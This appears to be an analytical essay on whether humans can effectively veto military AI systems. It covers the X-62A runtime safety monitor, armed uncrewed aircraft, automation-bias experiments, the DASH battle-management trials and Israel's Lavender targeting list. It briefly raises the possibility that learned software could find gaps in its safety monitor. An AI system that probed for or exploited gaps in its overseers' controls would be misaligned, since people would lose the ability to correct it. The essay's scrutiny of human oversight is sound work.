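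A safety trip cuts off whoever is flying, but Guardrails blends the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre, a level turn away from danger:

command sent to the aircraft = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−βh)

Here h is roughly the smallest safety margin the aircraft would have if it began the backup turn now, and β sets how early the software intervenes. The backup command gets 5 percent of the weight when βh is 3, half when βh is 0.7, and all of it when h reaches zero. The pilot therefore loses authority gradually and regains it by turning away.

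In one test, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then dive through a floor of 18,700 feet, and the software prevented both. In another, the software only capped the command at 4 g. When the pilot pulled hard, the aircraft exceeded that limit by a fraction of a g because the controls take a moment to respond.

Singletary and colleagues report success on all 14 test points, so they evidently counted the small overshoots as passes. Treating the 14 as independent trials gives an upper bound of 19 percent on the failure rate. This bound is looser than the 13 percent from the 21 ACE flights, but it covers how often the safeguard fails when somebody challenges it, which is the rate that matters. However, the challenger was a human pilot, and learned software might find gaps that a pilot would not think to look for.

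### Why a veto over flying is not a veto over firing

The X-62A's safety pilots could stop the AI from flying the aircraft. This is a different task from stopping it from attacking the wrong target, even if the same person has the controls for both.

A safety pilot can see the horizon, feel the acceleration and watch the other aircraft without relying on the AI. Someone controlling an armed drone at long range may have only a symbol on a screen, as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did. A needless takeover also does little harm in a test flight, because level flight is nearly always safe and the team can repeat the manoeuvre, whereas refusing a correct shot in combat may get someone killed. Taking control of an aircraft does not stop a missile it has already fired.

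The dogfights involved no decision about whom to attack, because everyone knew before take-off which aircraft was the opponent. The safety pilots therefore had no wrong target to refuse. TWZ reports that the safety trips included code to block some uses of weapons, but these were mock fights.

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticised the X-62A tests for lacking real-world sensors and uncooperative adversaries. The Air Force addressed the first criticism in April 2026. In *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*, Ryan (2026) reports that an AI program using live data from an infrared sensor intercepted a T-38 training jet 27 times in eight flights. A parallel programme, HAVE HOLIDAYS, tested rules meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their operators. Ryan does not report the results for those rules or how often safety pilots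 intervened. The intercepts show that the AI can follow a real aircraft using a real sensor, but it did not have to tell an enemy from a friend.

### VENOM

The Air Force has since extended the work to ordinary F-16s through a project called VENOM at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, where Colonel Hamilton, who told the retracted story of the killer drone, had led an operations group. *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the modified aircraft began flying in June 2026 and that AI took control in the air about a month later. Pilots remain in the cockpit to monitor the AI.

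DARPA (2026) says the pilot can change between human and AI control "with the flip of a switch", and calls this "human-on-the-loop" testing. Here the phrase means that the AI flies the aircraft unless the pilot objects, which does not imply that it could fire a weapon on the same terms. DARPA does not say whether the VENOM aircraft have anything like the X-62A's 200 monitored limits, which would matter if a pilot were slow to use the switch.

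The next programme, AI Reinforcements, will use VENOM to test several AI programs together, in preparation for pilots commanding teams of uncrewed aircraft. It is aimed at combat beyond visual range, where a pilot cannot check the AI's choice of target by looking out of the cockpit.

### Uncrewed aircraft with live missiles

The Air Force is already testing such aircraft under the name Collaborative Combat Aircraft. They have no safety pilot aboard, so a person can intervene only over a data link. In July 2026, the service announced that one of them, Anduril's YFQ-44A, had fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert at a "digital target" that existed only in software. On 30 November, it announced a similar shot by General Atomics' YFQ-42A (Rogoway, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*).

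According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, the aircraft "will not autonomously employ weapons", and the decision to release a weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator". But in the same announcement, General Dale White says the tests show that the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

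The two statements are consistent if the operator chooses a target and the software handles the steps after that. Anduril's account fits this reading. Its vice president Mark Shushnar told Breaking Defense (*In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone*, 2026) that the software received a target track, an operator ordered the aircraft to engage it, and the aircraft fired. Directive 3000.09 would normally class that as semi-autonomous and so exempt it from senior review. But "parameters" could also mean an area and a type of aircraft to attack, in which case the software would be selecting the target. The Air Force has not published the parameters, and its chief of staff, General Kenneth Wilsbach, declined to give further details of the July test for security reasons.

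Before the live shots, testers checked that the aircraft carried out operators' commands precisely. This is evidence that the system obeys, but the Air Force's release omits the number of trials and whether any command was an order to stop. In both live tests, the right decision was to fire. Even if both aircraft did exactly as ordered, two successes leave an upper bound of 78 percent on the rate of failing to fire on command, and they don't measure how often the system would fail to hold fire.

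The operator's job will probably also get harder. In October, an F-22 pilot controlled Anduril's drone from the cockpit for the first time (Trevithick, 2026, *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit*). The X-62A safety pilots each had only one AI to watch and good reason to distrust it, since Gray called the programs "completely unproven robots". The F-22, which will be the first fighter to direct these drones in the air, has one seat, so its pilot will have to fly and fight while deciding whether to trust a drone's target track. The Air Force approved production of both drones in June 2026, five months before it announced the YFQ-42A's first missile shot, and plans to buy at least 500 by 2032.

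## Experiments and wargames on whether people overrule the machine

An F-22 pilot who directs armed drones will have to decide when to distrust the drones' target tracks. Researchers can study decisions like this on the ground by giving people a task and advice that is sometimes wrong, then counting how often people follow the advice. The researchers can include as many errors as they like, whereas in both 2026 missile tests the right decision was to fire.

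An experiment has to measure both automation bias, which leads people to accept a machine's mistakes, and algorithm aversion, which leads them to reject its advice even when it is more reliable than they are. The crew of the Vincennes arguably showed algorithm aversion when they disbelieved correct data about an airliner.

### Friend or enemy

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which a political science journal published in 2024, reports the largest experiment on a military task. Michael Horowitz is the former official who helped revise Directive 3000.09. In 2022, polling firms gave the task to 9,000 adults, a thousand each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The Russian and Chinese samples included only city dwellers.

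Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They began with five practice rounds, which had no time limit and after which they learned whether they were right. In the ten real rounds that followed, they had 10 or 7 seconds and saw only part of the aircraft. After they answered, a "team member" usually recommended an answer, and they could keep their own or change it. The researchers randomly varied whether this adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether its advice was right. In about one round in nine, participants got no advice and their first answer stood.

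People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the rate depended on how much they knew about AI and how often they had used it. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with the least background in AI changed their answers 20 percent of the time, those with a moderate amount 25 percent, and those with the most 16 percent. They compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

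The right-hand end of that curve is based on few people. Three quarters of the responses came from people who scored below about 0.31 on an index that ran to nearly 0.9, and only 25 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly. Switching also doesn't necessarily show automation bias, since changing a wrong answer to a right one counts as a switch. A separate analysis of people with little confidence in their own ability is more informative. Among those with little AI background, about half of the changes were improvements, compared with nearly 70 percent among those with a lot.

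A bigger difficulty is that most participants were bad at the task. They averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, or 53 percent, when guessing would give 50 percent. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by deferring to a well-tested adviser, so much of the switching may have been sensible. The results may apply best to an operator who has little information besides the machine's label.

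Participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, which probably made them more independent than they would be at a weapon's console. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado saw the computer's missile symbol first and had no earlier judgement of their own to defend.

### West Point cadets

In May 2025, researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The cadets had not yet served as officers, and the researchers recommend repeating the experiment with sergeants and mid-career officers, who may behave differently.

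In the main result, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of the easier rounds, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. Cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of rounds and the public in 45.1 percent. These percentages are easy to misread because they seem to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. The 236 cadets played five easier rounds each, and four of the nine conditions used an AI, so about 524 of their easier rounds would have included AI advice. The paper bases its cadet percentages on 516 rounds, which is close to that total.

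Only about half of those rounds, some 258, would have contained wrong advice. The cadets followed it 20 times, or in about 8 percent of those cases, compared with about 18 percent for the public. A regression in the paper that uses only rounds with wrong advice gives almost the same results, 8.3 and 18.2 percent.

The most relevant figure for a veto is how often people give up a right answer because a machine disagrees. If the cadets started with the right answer 77 percent of the time, as they did when practicing, they had about 199 right answers and gave up 20 of them, or 10 percent. By the same calculation, the public, who got 52 percent right when practicing, gave up 143 out of 414, or 35 percent. These are rough estimates, because people may have been less accurate under time pressure. Many of the public's right answers were also lucky guesses, which are reasonable to abandon.

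The figure for rejecting correct advice is less trustworthy. The cadets' 229 rejections would be 89 percent of the roughly 258 rounds with correct advice, which is hard to believe of people who otherwise behaved sensibly. The count probably includes rounds in which the cadet was already right and the AI agreed, so there was nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues say they limited the analysis to advice that contradicted the first answer, but that would have left about half as many rounds. They acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. Their conclusion that aversion is much more common than automation bias therefore rests on a count that should be redone.

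The cadets seem to have resisted bad advice better than the public. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helps, since all West Point cadets learn about AI and about decisions with serious consequences. But in their regression, a person's AI background did not predict whether they followed wrong advice, and the study did not test any particular training. The groups also differed in nationality and sex, and the public had answered three years earlier, when fewer people had experience with chatbots.

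Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often for advisers with "extensive testing" as for those still being tested, 8.5 percent against 4.6. Whether the adviser was human made little difference. The paper's summary table has cadets switching about twice as often overall as these rates imply, so the ratio is probably more reliable than the rates. The researchers interpret the greater reliance on tested advisers as trust properly matched to evidence. However, they had assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the "tested" adviser was no more accurate. The cadets were relying on an assurance about testing that they could not check. Officers in service will often have to do the same, so an exaggerated test report could make them less likely to use their veto.

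### Whether explanations or delays help

One remedy is to have the software explain its recommendation, though an explanation can sound just as convincing when the target is wrong. According to a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite, the most effective designs make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

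Neither aircraft experiment tested a compulsory delay before people accepted the advice. A delay helps only if the person can learn something during it. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado because its flight path was about to change. But in the harder rounds of the aircraft task, the researchers sometimes hid one of the identifying features completely, and waiting would not have revealed it.

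*Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) reports a simulator study by CAE, a company that sells military training. The study recruited 14 pilots with military backgrounds and 14 people with little or no flying experience. Each sat in an F-16 simulator and directed four drones against enemy air defences. A tablet combined the drones' sensor data into a confidence score for each suspected target, and a score above 80 percent amounted to a recommendation to attack. Some scores were deliberately misleading. Participants could check a score against each drone's own readings, but in half the missions they also had to steer around hostile boats.

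The researchers recorded how often people complied with the recommendations, and their accuracy, workload and trust. This design comes much closer to a real veto than the aircraft survey, because participants could check, but checking took attention away from other work. However, the scores were misleading for 11 of the 20 tracks each participant saw, and participants received reports on whether each decision had been right. This is unrealistic, because anyone in that position would soon become suspicious.

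Kahn and colleagues quote a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation bias errors when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Operators of a reliable machine therefore get little practice at overruling it and have good reason to stop checking its output.

### The DASH trials

Serving personnel have taken part in larger experiments, but these mainly measured planning speed. In 2025 the US Air Force held three trials called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, at an unclassified office in Las Vegas. Software teams from companies and the Air Force built AI tools for battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and match weapons to targets. The organisers then compared crews' results with and without the tools. Two more trials followed in 2026.

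| Trial | What the software did | Speed reported | Quality reported | Refusals reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Proposed what could be done about each unit or event | Seven times faster | Errors "on par" with humans | None |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Chose weapons for targets | Under 10 seconds | Errors similar to humans' | None |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Drew up multi-step battle plans | Under 1 minute, against about 19 | 97 percent viable for the best tool, against 48 percent for humans | None |
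| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | Five or six tasks in the time of one, according to one captain | Analysis under way | None |
| DASH, July 2026 | Handled data for a joint Air Force and Space Force crew | No figure | No figure | None |

"None" in the last column means that the Air Force published no count, not that operators accepted everything.

DASH 2 was the 2025 trial that came closest to a decision to attack. The U.S. Department of War release *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that the machines generated 30 times more options than human-only teams. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A person reviewing all of one tool's solutions in that hour would have had about 0.6 seconds for each.

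Nobody can veto options at that rate, so the software has to rank them and the operator looks at the top few. The operator can reject the first option but will probably never see the 200th, even if it is the best. One company's recommendations were valid only about 70 percent of the time, although officials said a single correction to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 percent. At 70 percent, a list of 300 options would include about 90 invalid ones.

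Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team that led the trials, was more cautious than the release. He told The War Zone (*Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*) that the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". His example was software that paired a target with an infrared weapon without allowing for cloud. He expected to need a human in the loop "for the foreseeable future" to catch such mistakes.

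Claude's figures also differ from the official ones. He recalled that the software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while the operators produced three in 16 minutes, which would make the software about 120 times faster. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the team, put the software's advantage at 16 times for speed and 30 times for quantity. The two men may have been measuring different things, such as the software's running time in one case and a crew's whole decision in the other, but neither specified the interval he meant.

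### How the Air Force scored the plans

In DASH 3, crews from the United States, Canada and Britain planned operations such as long-range strikes and moving aircraft to new bases. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, reports that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48 percent of the humans' plans. This compares the best of several tools with a typical human result. The Air Force did not publish the other tools' scores or the best human crew's.

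It also did not publish the number of plans. If judges approved 32 out of 33, the score would be 97 percent, but the tool's true rate could be as low as 84 percent. If they approved 970 out of 1,000, the true rate would almost certainly be above 95 percent. Ohlund's statement that his team observed no hallucinations has the same problem, since readers don't know how many outputs the team checked.

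The Air Force evaluated the plans itself, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). Henley does not identify the judges or say whether they knew which plans came from software. Officers can disagree about whether a plan is viable, so an organisation that wants the tools to succeed should at least hide each plan's source from the people scoring it.

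Ohlund was more candid in his interview with Breaking Defense than in the release. The organisers had deliberately given people unfamiliar problems, put them under stress and limited them to an hour. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company with the 97 percent score had reformatted every spreadsheet and translated the written briefings so that its software could process them. None of the tools was ready for operational use, and drawing up courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

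These remarks make the result much less surprising. It shows that software with carefully prepared data can outperform people who are under stress and doing work they were not trained for, but it does not establish how the two would compare on a crew's usual job. The simulation also could not fully represent weather, the source of Claude's example of a bad plan, so staff introduced closed airfields and delays by hand.

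Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reports that the DASH 1 crew worked through one scenario without AI and then a "similar but not identical" one with it, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from an easier second scenario. Practice is unlikely to explain a seven-fold gain in speed, but it could easily affect a claim that error rates were the same with and without AI.

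### Refusals in the DASH trials

To judge the human veto, an outsider would need to know how many wrong recommendations the crews saw, how many of those they rejected, and how many good recommendations they rejected. The Air Force has published none of this for any of the five trials, though it may have the data. The 711th Human Performance Wing, an Air Force research unit, recorded operators' performance, workload and teamwork in DASH 2. In the July 2026 trial, software assessed the crews' runs as they happened, according to Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*. The rules of engagement in that scenario changed while the crew was working, which would be a good time to test whether people refuse a recommendation that was acceptable before the change.

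The best available evidence is anecdotal. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH 3, called some of the AI's outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. She evidently checked them and found faults, so her veto worked at least some of the time. She also said she had come to trust the system more, which the Air Force presented as a success. More trust is an improvement only if she kept checking for faults. The War Zone mentions a clearer refusal in an earlier DARPA test, in which a pilot switched off an AI assistant because he was convinced it would endanger him.

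The setting may have made it hard to learn how people treat unfamiliar software. DefenseScoop, whose reporter watched part of DASH 2, found that company teams often sat beside the operators, who explained what was wrong so that the programmers could fix it. The Air Force asked the reporter not to name the companies. The tools often displayed reasons for their rankings, which made battle managers more confident, but there are no published figures on whether they were more confident in good recommendations than in bad ones. These arrangements are reasonable in developmental testing, but they provide weak evidence of how a crew would behave in real operations with no programmer to ask.

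Officials expect to give the software more of the work. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund describes a "human on the loop" as someone who will "just make some final decisions" after the computer has made, prioritised and sequenced all the recommendations. The phrase usually refers to exception mode, but Ohlund is describing consent mode, since the person still has to decide, though without having taken any part in preparing the recommendations. Ohlund also said that the trials had "just grasped the edge" of what such a system would need to do.

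The May 2026 trial, MASH, moved in this direction by connecting tools from different companies. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* describes one tool that identified objects, another that matched weapons to them, and a third that produced plans. Errors can accumulate in such a chain. If each tool were right 97 percent of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right 91 percent of the time. If each were right 70 percent of the time, the figure would be 34 percent. An operator who sees only the finished plan may not notice that the first tool misidentified the target, because the later steps will be consistent with the mistake.

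### Wargames and the price of refusing

Wargames allow more freedom than these trials because the weapons don't have to exist, but the designer usually decides how the machines behave before anyone starts playing. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) compared remotely operated combat vehicles with fully autonomous ones. They used a commercial tabletop game, changing its rules and its engagement statistics, the numbers that determine who hits whom. Such a game can show how a commander might use the vehicles, but not how often a vehicle would pick the wrong target, because that number has to come from the rules. The comparison also leaves out consent mode.

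*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020), a report for the US research organisation RAND, is about how AI and autonomous systems might affect deterrence and escalation between states. A game on that subject can show whether leaders would switch their weapons to exception mode in a crisis, a decision that affects everyone else's veto. Whether an operator would then notice a false track is a separate question. To study technical failures, Wong and colleagues suggest looking at past cases in which autonomous systems accidentally attacked friendly forces or civilians. They also call for more wargames at the operational and strategic levels.

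If a game does let players refuse, its scoring will strongly influence how often they do. Suppose a player thinks there is a probability p that the machine is wrong. W is the number of points lost for a wrong attack, and M is the number lost for stopping a right one. Refusing is worthwhile when

p × W > (1 − p) × M, or p > M / (M + W)

If a wargame deducts 100 points for losing a ship and 10 for shooting down a friendly aircraft, a sensible player will refuse to let the machine fire only when at least 91 percent sure that it is wrong. If the game also deducts 100 points for the aircraft, the threshold falls to 50 percent. If the designer forgot to deduct points for friendly fire, a player who wants to win will never refuse. A report that "players rarely overruled the AI" therefore means little unless it gives the scoring rules and a log of each refusal, including what the player knew at the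 time.

Some recent games use language models, the software behind chatbots, as players. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues had 107 national security experts play through a fictional US-China crisis and compared their choices with those of players simulated by language models. The comparison can help test whether a model would recommend riskier actions than an expert, but not whether the experts would have overruled a model's advice, because the models replaced the humans rather than advising them.

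When models play every side, no person in the game can refuse anything. Researchers disagree even about what such games reveal about the models. An earlier study by Payne links escalation partly to training data that contain many more arguments for escalating than for backing down. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* suggests that escalation depends on the objectives the game gives the models. Its evidence is three cases with a few runs each, which it says cannot settle the question. It also changed two things at once, leaving out specified goals and allowing free-form moves instead of a menu, so it cannot show which change mattered. If a small change in the rules can alter the result this much, these games are not a sound basis for predicting how an actual headquarters would behave.

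### Fear, fatigue and rank

Soldiers could reasonably object that none of this resembles combat. The cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes and earned them a little course credit. No lives depended on their answers, and none of them had been awake for 20 hours. Fear might make people more likely to accept a machine's warning of an incoming missile, and fatigue should make them check less. Both would probably make the veto weaker than it looks in an experiment, although fear of killing a comrade could make some people refuse too often.

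Rank may matter more than either. In the aircraft task, participants could disagree with the adviser without explaining themselves. An officer who refuses a recommended attack may have to justify that to a commander who wanted it, while one who approves a bad attack can blame the software. Kahn and colleagues recognise part of this problem, warning that an organisation's procedures could instruct people to trust an algorithm more than it deserves. They suggest studying this with teams in a laboratory. Researchers could do so fairly easily by having a senior officer ask half the participants to explain every refusal and the other half every approval, then comparing how many planted errors each group caught.

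Real missile-defence engagements are too rare and too secret to study, so experiments are the best evidence available. US Patriots fired in only 11 engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This justifies running experiments, but not treating their percentages as battlefield rates. Cadets followed 8 percent of the wrong advice they received, but that figure is a poor guide to what a tired lieutenant would do. The difference between two groups in the same experiment is better evidence, because the absence of fear and fatigue affects both groups. Even then, an interface that helps rested people may not help exhausted ones.

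Armies now use software that recommends targets on land to support thousands of strikes, so a shortage of cases is no longer a good excuse for not measuring how often people overrule it. Each recommendation that a person accepts or rejects can leave a record. Investigators could compare those records with what was later found at the site, and commanders could plant errors in exercises with the same crews. A military could publish the resulting rates without naming a target, but a refusal rate would be of little use unless someone had also established which refusals were right.

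## Israel's Lavender system and the twenty-second review

Lavender is a computer system that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) has used in Gaza to help identify members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, revealed the system six months into the war. Six unnamed intelligence officers told Abraham that it proposed people to bomb and that humans approved its proposals in seconds. The IDF denies that AI selects its targets. Both sides agree that a person approved each strike, but they dispute how much of a check that approval was.

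### What the officers described

Lavender gave almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely that person was to be a militant. Anyone who scored above a threshold became a potential target, however low their suspected rank. The list had about 37,000 names at its peak.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and concluded that Lavender had identified about 90 percent of them correctly. The army then gave officers sweeping permission to adopt Lavender's lists without having to find out why the system had picked someone or look at the raw intelligence. One officer told Abraham that he normally spent about "20 seconds" on each name before authorising a bombing, just long enough to confirm that the target was male, which he could do by listening to a voice. The army assumed that the armed wings had no women,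 so a woman on the list had to be a mistake. The officer handled dozens of names a day and felt that he had "zero added value", as Common Dreams recounts.

Another program, "Where's Daddy?", tracked listed men and signalled when they entered their family homes. The air force often bombed them there at night, so a strike on a man listed by mistake could kill his whole household.

Lavender was used in consent mode, and nothing in the officers' accounts suggests that the software ever overrode a refusal. But someone who hears only a man's voice has almost no way to tell that he is not a militant, so the veto did not meet the first of its four conditions.

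### What the IDF denies

The IDF rejected most of this in a reply that the Guardian printed as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). It said that it had no AI system that identified terrorist operatives or tried to predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people the military could attack. According to the IDF, analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the definitions in international law and the IDF's own, stricter rules. The IDF said that it also had to weigh the expected civilian harm for each target individually, and that it did not strike when the harm would be excessive.

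The IDF repeated and extended its denial in September and October 2026, after the release of *NAZA*, a documentary whose title is the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. The IDF said that AI has "never independently selected targets", and that authorised intelligence officers identify them, other professionals plan the strikes, and operational commanders decide. It also said that binding directives have never automatically permitted strikes that put a fixed number of civilians at risk (Ben Kimon, *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*, 2026). A military official told i24NEWS, an Israeli broadcaster, that targeting has seven stages and that the film's interviewees had worked only in the first (*IDF: ‘NAZA’ documentary misrepresents Gaza targeting process*, 2026).

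Much of the IDF's denial is compatible with the officers' account. The IDF mostly describes what its directives require and who makes the decision, while the officers describe what they did. A directive can require an independent examination, and a busy unit can still spend only 20 seconds on it. The two accounts conflict directly on whether Lavender estimated who was a militant. The IDF calls Lavender a "database", which is an odd word for something that scored people, though it could mean only the stored information and not the software that ranked them.

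### Later evidence

Later reporting supports parts of both accounts. In a December 2024 article reprinted by the NZ Herald, The Washington Post quoted an intelligence official as saying that an officer had to sign off on any recommendation from the IDF's "big data processing" systems. The IDF told The Washington Post that the tools had, if anything, reduced collateral damage. But according to The Jerusalem Post's summary, the article also found that senior officers had argued about whether the recommendations received enough scrutiny. That finding, from a different newsroom, supports the six officers' main complaint.

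*NAZA* (Abraham and Szor, 2026) has more witnesses but is weaker confirmation. Its directors say they interviewed 24 soldiers, mostly intelligence officers, and had already published some of the testimony as news reports. Abraham also wrote the 2024 investigation, so some of the 24 may be among the original six. One interviewee describes knowing in hundreds of cases that a family was at home and then clearing the strike.

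The IDF objects that the accounts include no checkable dates, places or casualty figures, according to i24NEWS's *The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts* (2026). This is a fair criticism of the film, *NAZA*, though only an IDF representative had seen it, at a public screening. The Guardian, which produced the film, replies that it compared the testimony with leaked classified documents and that some interviewees had given final approval for strikes. If some had, the official was wrong to place them all in the first stage.

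i24NEWS's *IDF disputes allegations in documentary NAZA* (2026) notes that the IDF still hasn't said how often officers overrode the AI tools' recommendations. That figure would help more than another denial. The 20 seconds and the 90 percent both still depend on the word of anonymous officers, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces’ Use of AI in Gaza*, from a British defence think tank, cautions that outsiders can't fully judge such claims without access to the systems.

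### What the sample check measured

If the officers are right, the sample check led to Lavender's wide use. It measured precision, the share of listed people who belonged on the list. The unit that wanted to use the system ran the check itself, and there is no public report of it.

A 10 percent error rate would mean that the system wrongly marked about 3,700 of the 37,000 people. The number of these people the air force killed can't be estimated from this, because nobody has published how many listed people it attacked. The 3,700 figure is also rough because the error rate comes from a sample. If the staff checked 300 names and found 30 mistakes, the true error rate could plausibly be from 7 to 14 percent, or about 2,600 to 5,100 people.

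The result described as "90 percent accurate" could also be reported using other figures. Suppose Gaza had 2.3 million residents and Lavender wrongly listed 3,700 civilians, or 0.16 percent of them. A spokesperson could truthfully say that the system correctly left out 99.8 percent of civilians. Neither the 90 percent figure nor the 99.8 percent figure accounts for the militants Lavender missed.

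It is less clear what the checkers compared the list with. They could not ask the people on it, so they presumably used other intelligence files. If those files drew on the same intercepted calls and phone records as Lavender, the checkers would have repeated some of its mistakes and counted them as correct. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools the IDF used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

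The estimate depends even more on what the checkers counted as an error. One of Abraham's sources objected that the developers had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. Hamas governed Gaza, so its payroll included police officers and rescue workers as well as fighters. If the checkers counted a rescue worker as affiliated with Hamas, that name went into the 90 percent, even though the law would normally protect the worker as a civilian. The number of civilians on the list could therefore be well above 3,700. It could also be lower, if the checkers marked a name as an error whenever the evidence was thin.

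Some mistakes arose only after the check. People in Gaza passed their phones on to relatives or strangers, and a strike could then hit the new owner. Checking whether a sample of names belongs to militants doesn't show whether those militants still carry their phones. Confirming that the voice is male would not help much either, since the new owner was often a man.

Abraham's sources said that the army also changed the threshold, and that a lower one brought in police and civil defence staff. An accuracy figure measured at one threshold is a poor guide to accuracy at another, because with any useful score, the people just above the line are the least certain cases. Suppose, using invented figures, that a strict threshold produces 20,000 names, of which 5 percent are wrong, and a looser one adds 17,000 names, of which 16 percent are wrong. The whole list has an error rate of about 10 percent,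 but the added names are more than three times as likely to be wrong as the original ones.

The sample check tested the list, not the people reviewing it. To test the veto, the unit would have had to add names it knew to be wrong, give reviewers their usual 20 seconds, and count how many they rejected, and there is no sign that anyone did this.

### 20 seconds or 20 minutes

At the 20 seconds per name the officers described, reviewing 37,000 names would take about 206 hours, compared with about 12,333 hours at 20 minutes each.

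| Time per name | Total for 37,000 names | Fifty reviewers working eight hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | Half a day |
| 2 minutes | 1,233 hours | 3 days |
| 20 minutes | 12,333 hours | 31 days |

An intelligence service at war would find it hard, but not impossible, to spare fifty trained analysts for a month. If the longer reviews had caught half of the 3,700 wrong names, they would have taken less than seven hours of work for each person removed from the list. They might have caught fewer, because some files probably held nothing that would have exposed the mistake.

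The male-only check could do very little because it caught a wrong name only when the target was a woman. Lavender's mistakes tended to be people who resembled militants in the data, such as policemen or militants' relatives, so most of them were probably men. If 90 percent were men, the check would remove 370 of the 3,700 wrong names and raise the list's accuracy from 90 to 90.9 percent.

A Patriot crew has only seconds to decide because a missile is on its way, but the officers reviewing Lavender's targets had no such deadline. In a strike on a man at home, the urgent part is knowing when he is there, which the "Where's Daddy?" system tracked. Officers could have verified his identity days earlier. The number of names didn't require reviews quite that short either. If "dozens" of names a day meant 50, an officer spending 20 seconds on each would finish in about 17 minutes. In an eight-hour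 shift, the same officer could have spent 20 minutes on each of 24 names.

### How 90 percent became a reason to stop checking

An accuracy of 90 percent could be a reason for careful review, since one name in ten is wrong and the penalty is death. According to the officers, the army took it as a reason not to review carefully. From a manager's point of view, nine out of ten careful reviews would change nothing, and each would delay a strike. This reasoning treats the list like a batch of goods with an acceptable defect rate. Abraham's sources described much the same attitude, saying the army handled mistakes statistically. But 90 percent is an average over thousands of people and can't show what is in any one person's file.

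The figure also gave reviewers something to rely on when they had no evidence of their own, much as an assurance of extensive testing swayed the West Point cadets.

The number of people wrongly listed depends on the length of the list as well as its error rate. Defenders of Lavender could argue that analysts working by hand may be wrong more than one time in ten, and the IDF has not published a rate for comparison. But if analysts had produced 2,000 names by hand and 15 percent were wrong, 300 people would have been put at risk by mistake, compared with 3,700 on Lavender's more accurate list. In *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, a fiercely critical opinion article for +972, Ben Daniel (2026) similarly argues that greater accuracy does not amount to restraint, because a more precise system can justify far more attacks.

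### Pressure from above

The demand for targets started with the prime minister. Ben Daniel repeats a report in the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth about a cabinet meeting some 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, said the air force had struck 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000. Halevi explained that too few targets had been approved. Netanyahu replied that he didn't care about targets and told him to bring down buildings. By 10 November 2023 the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in 35 days, or about 430 a day. Many of these were buildings or tunnels that had nothing to do with Lavender, but the total shows that commanders were counting the number of targets attacked.

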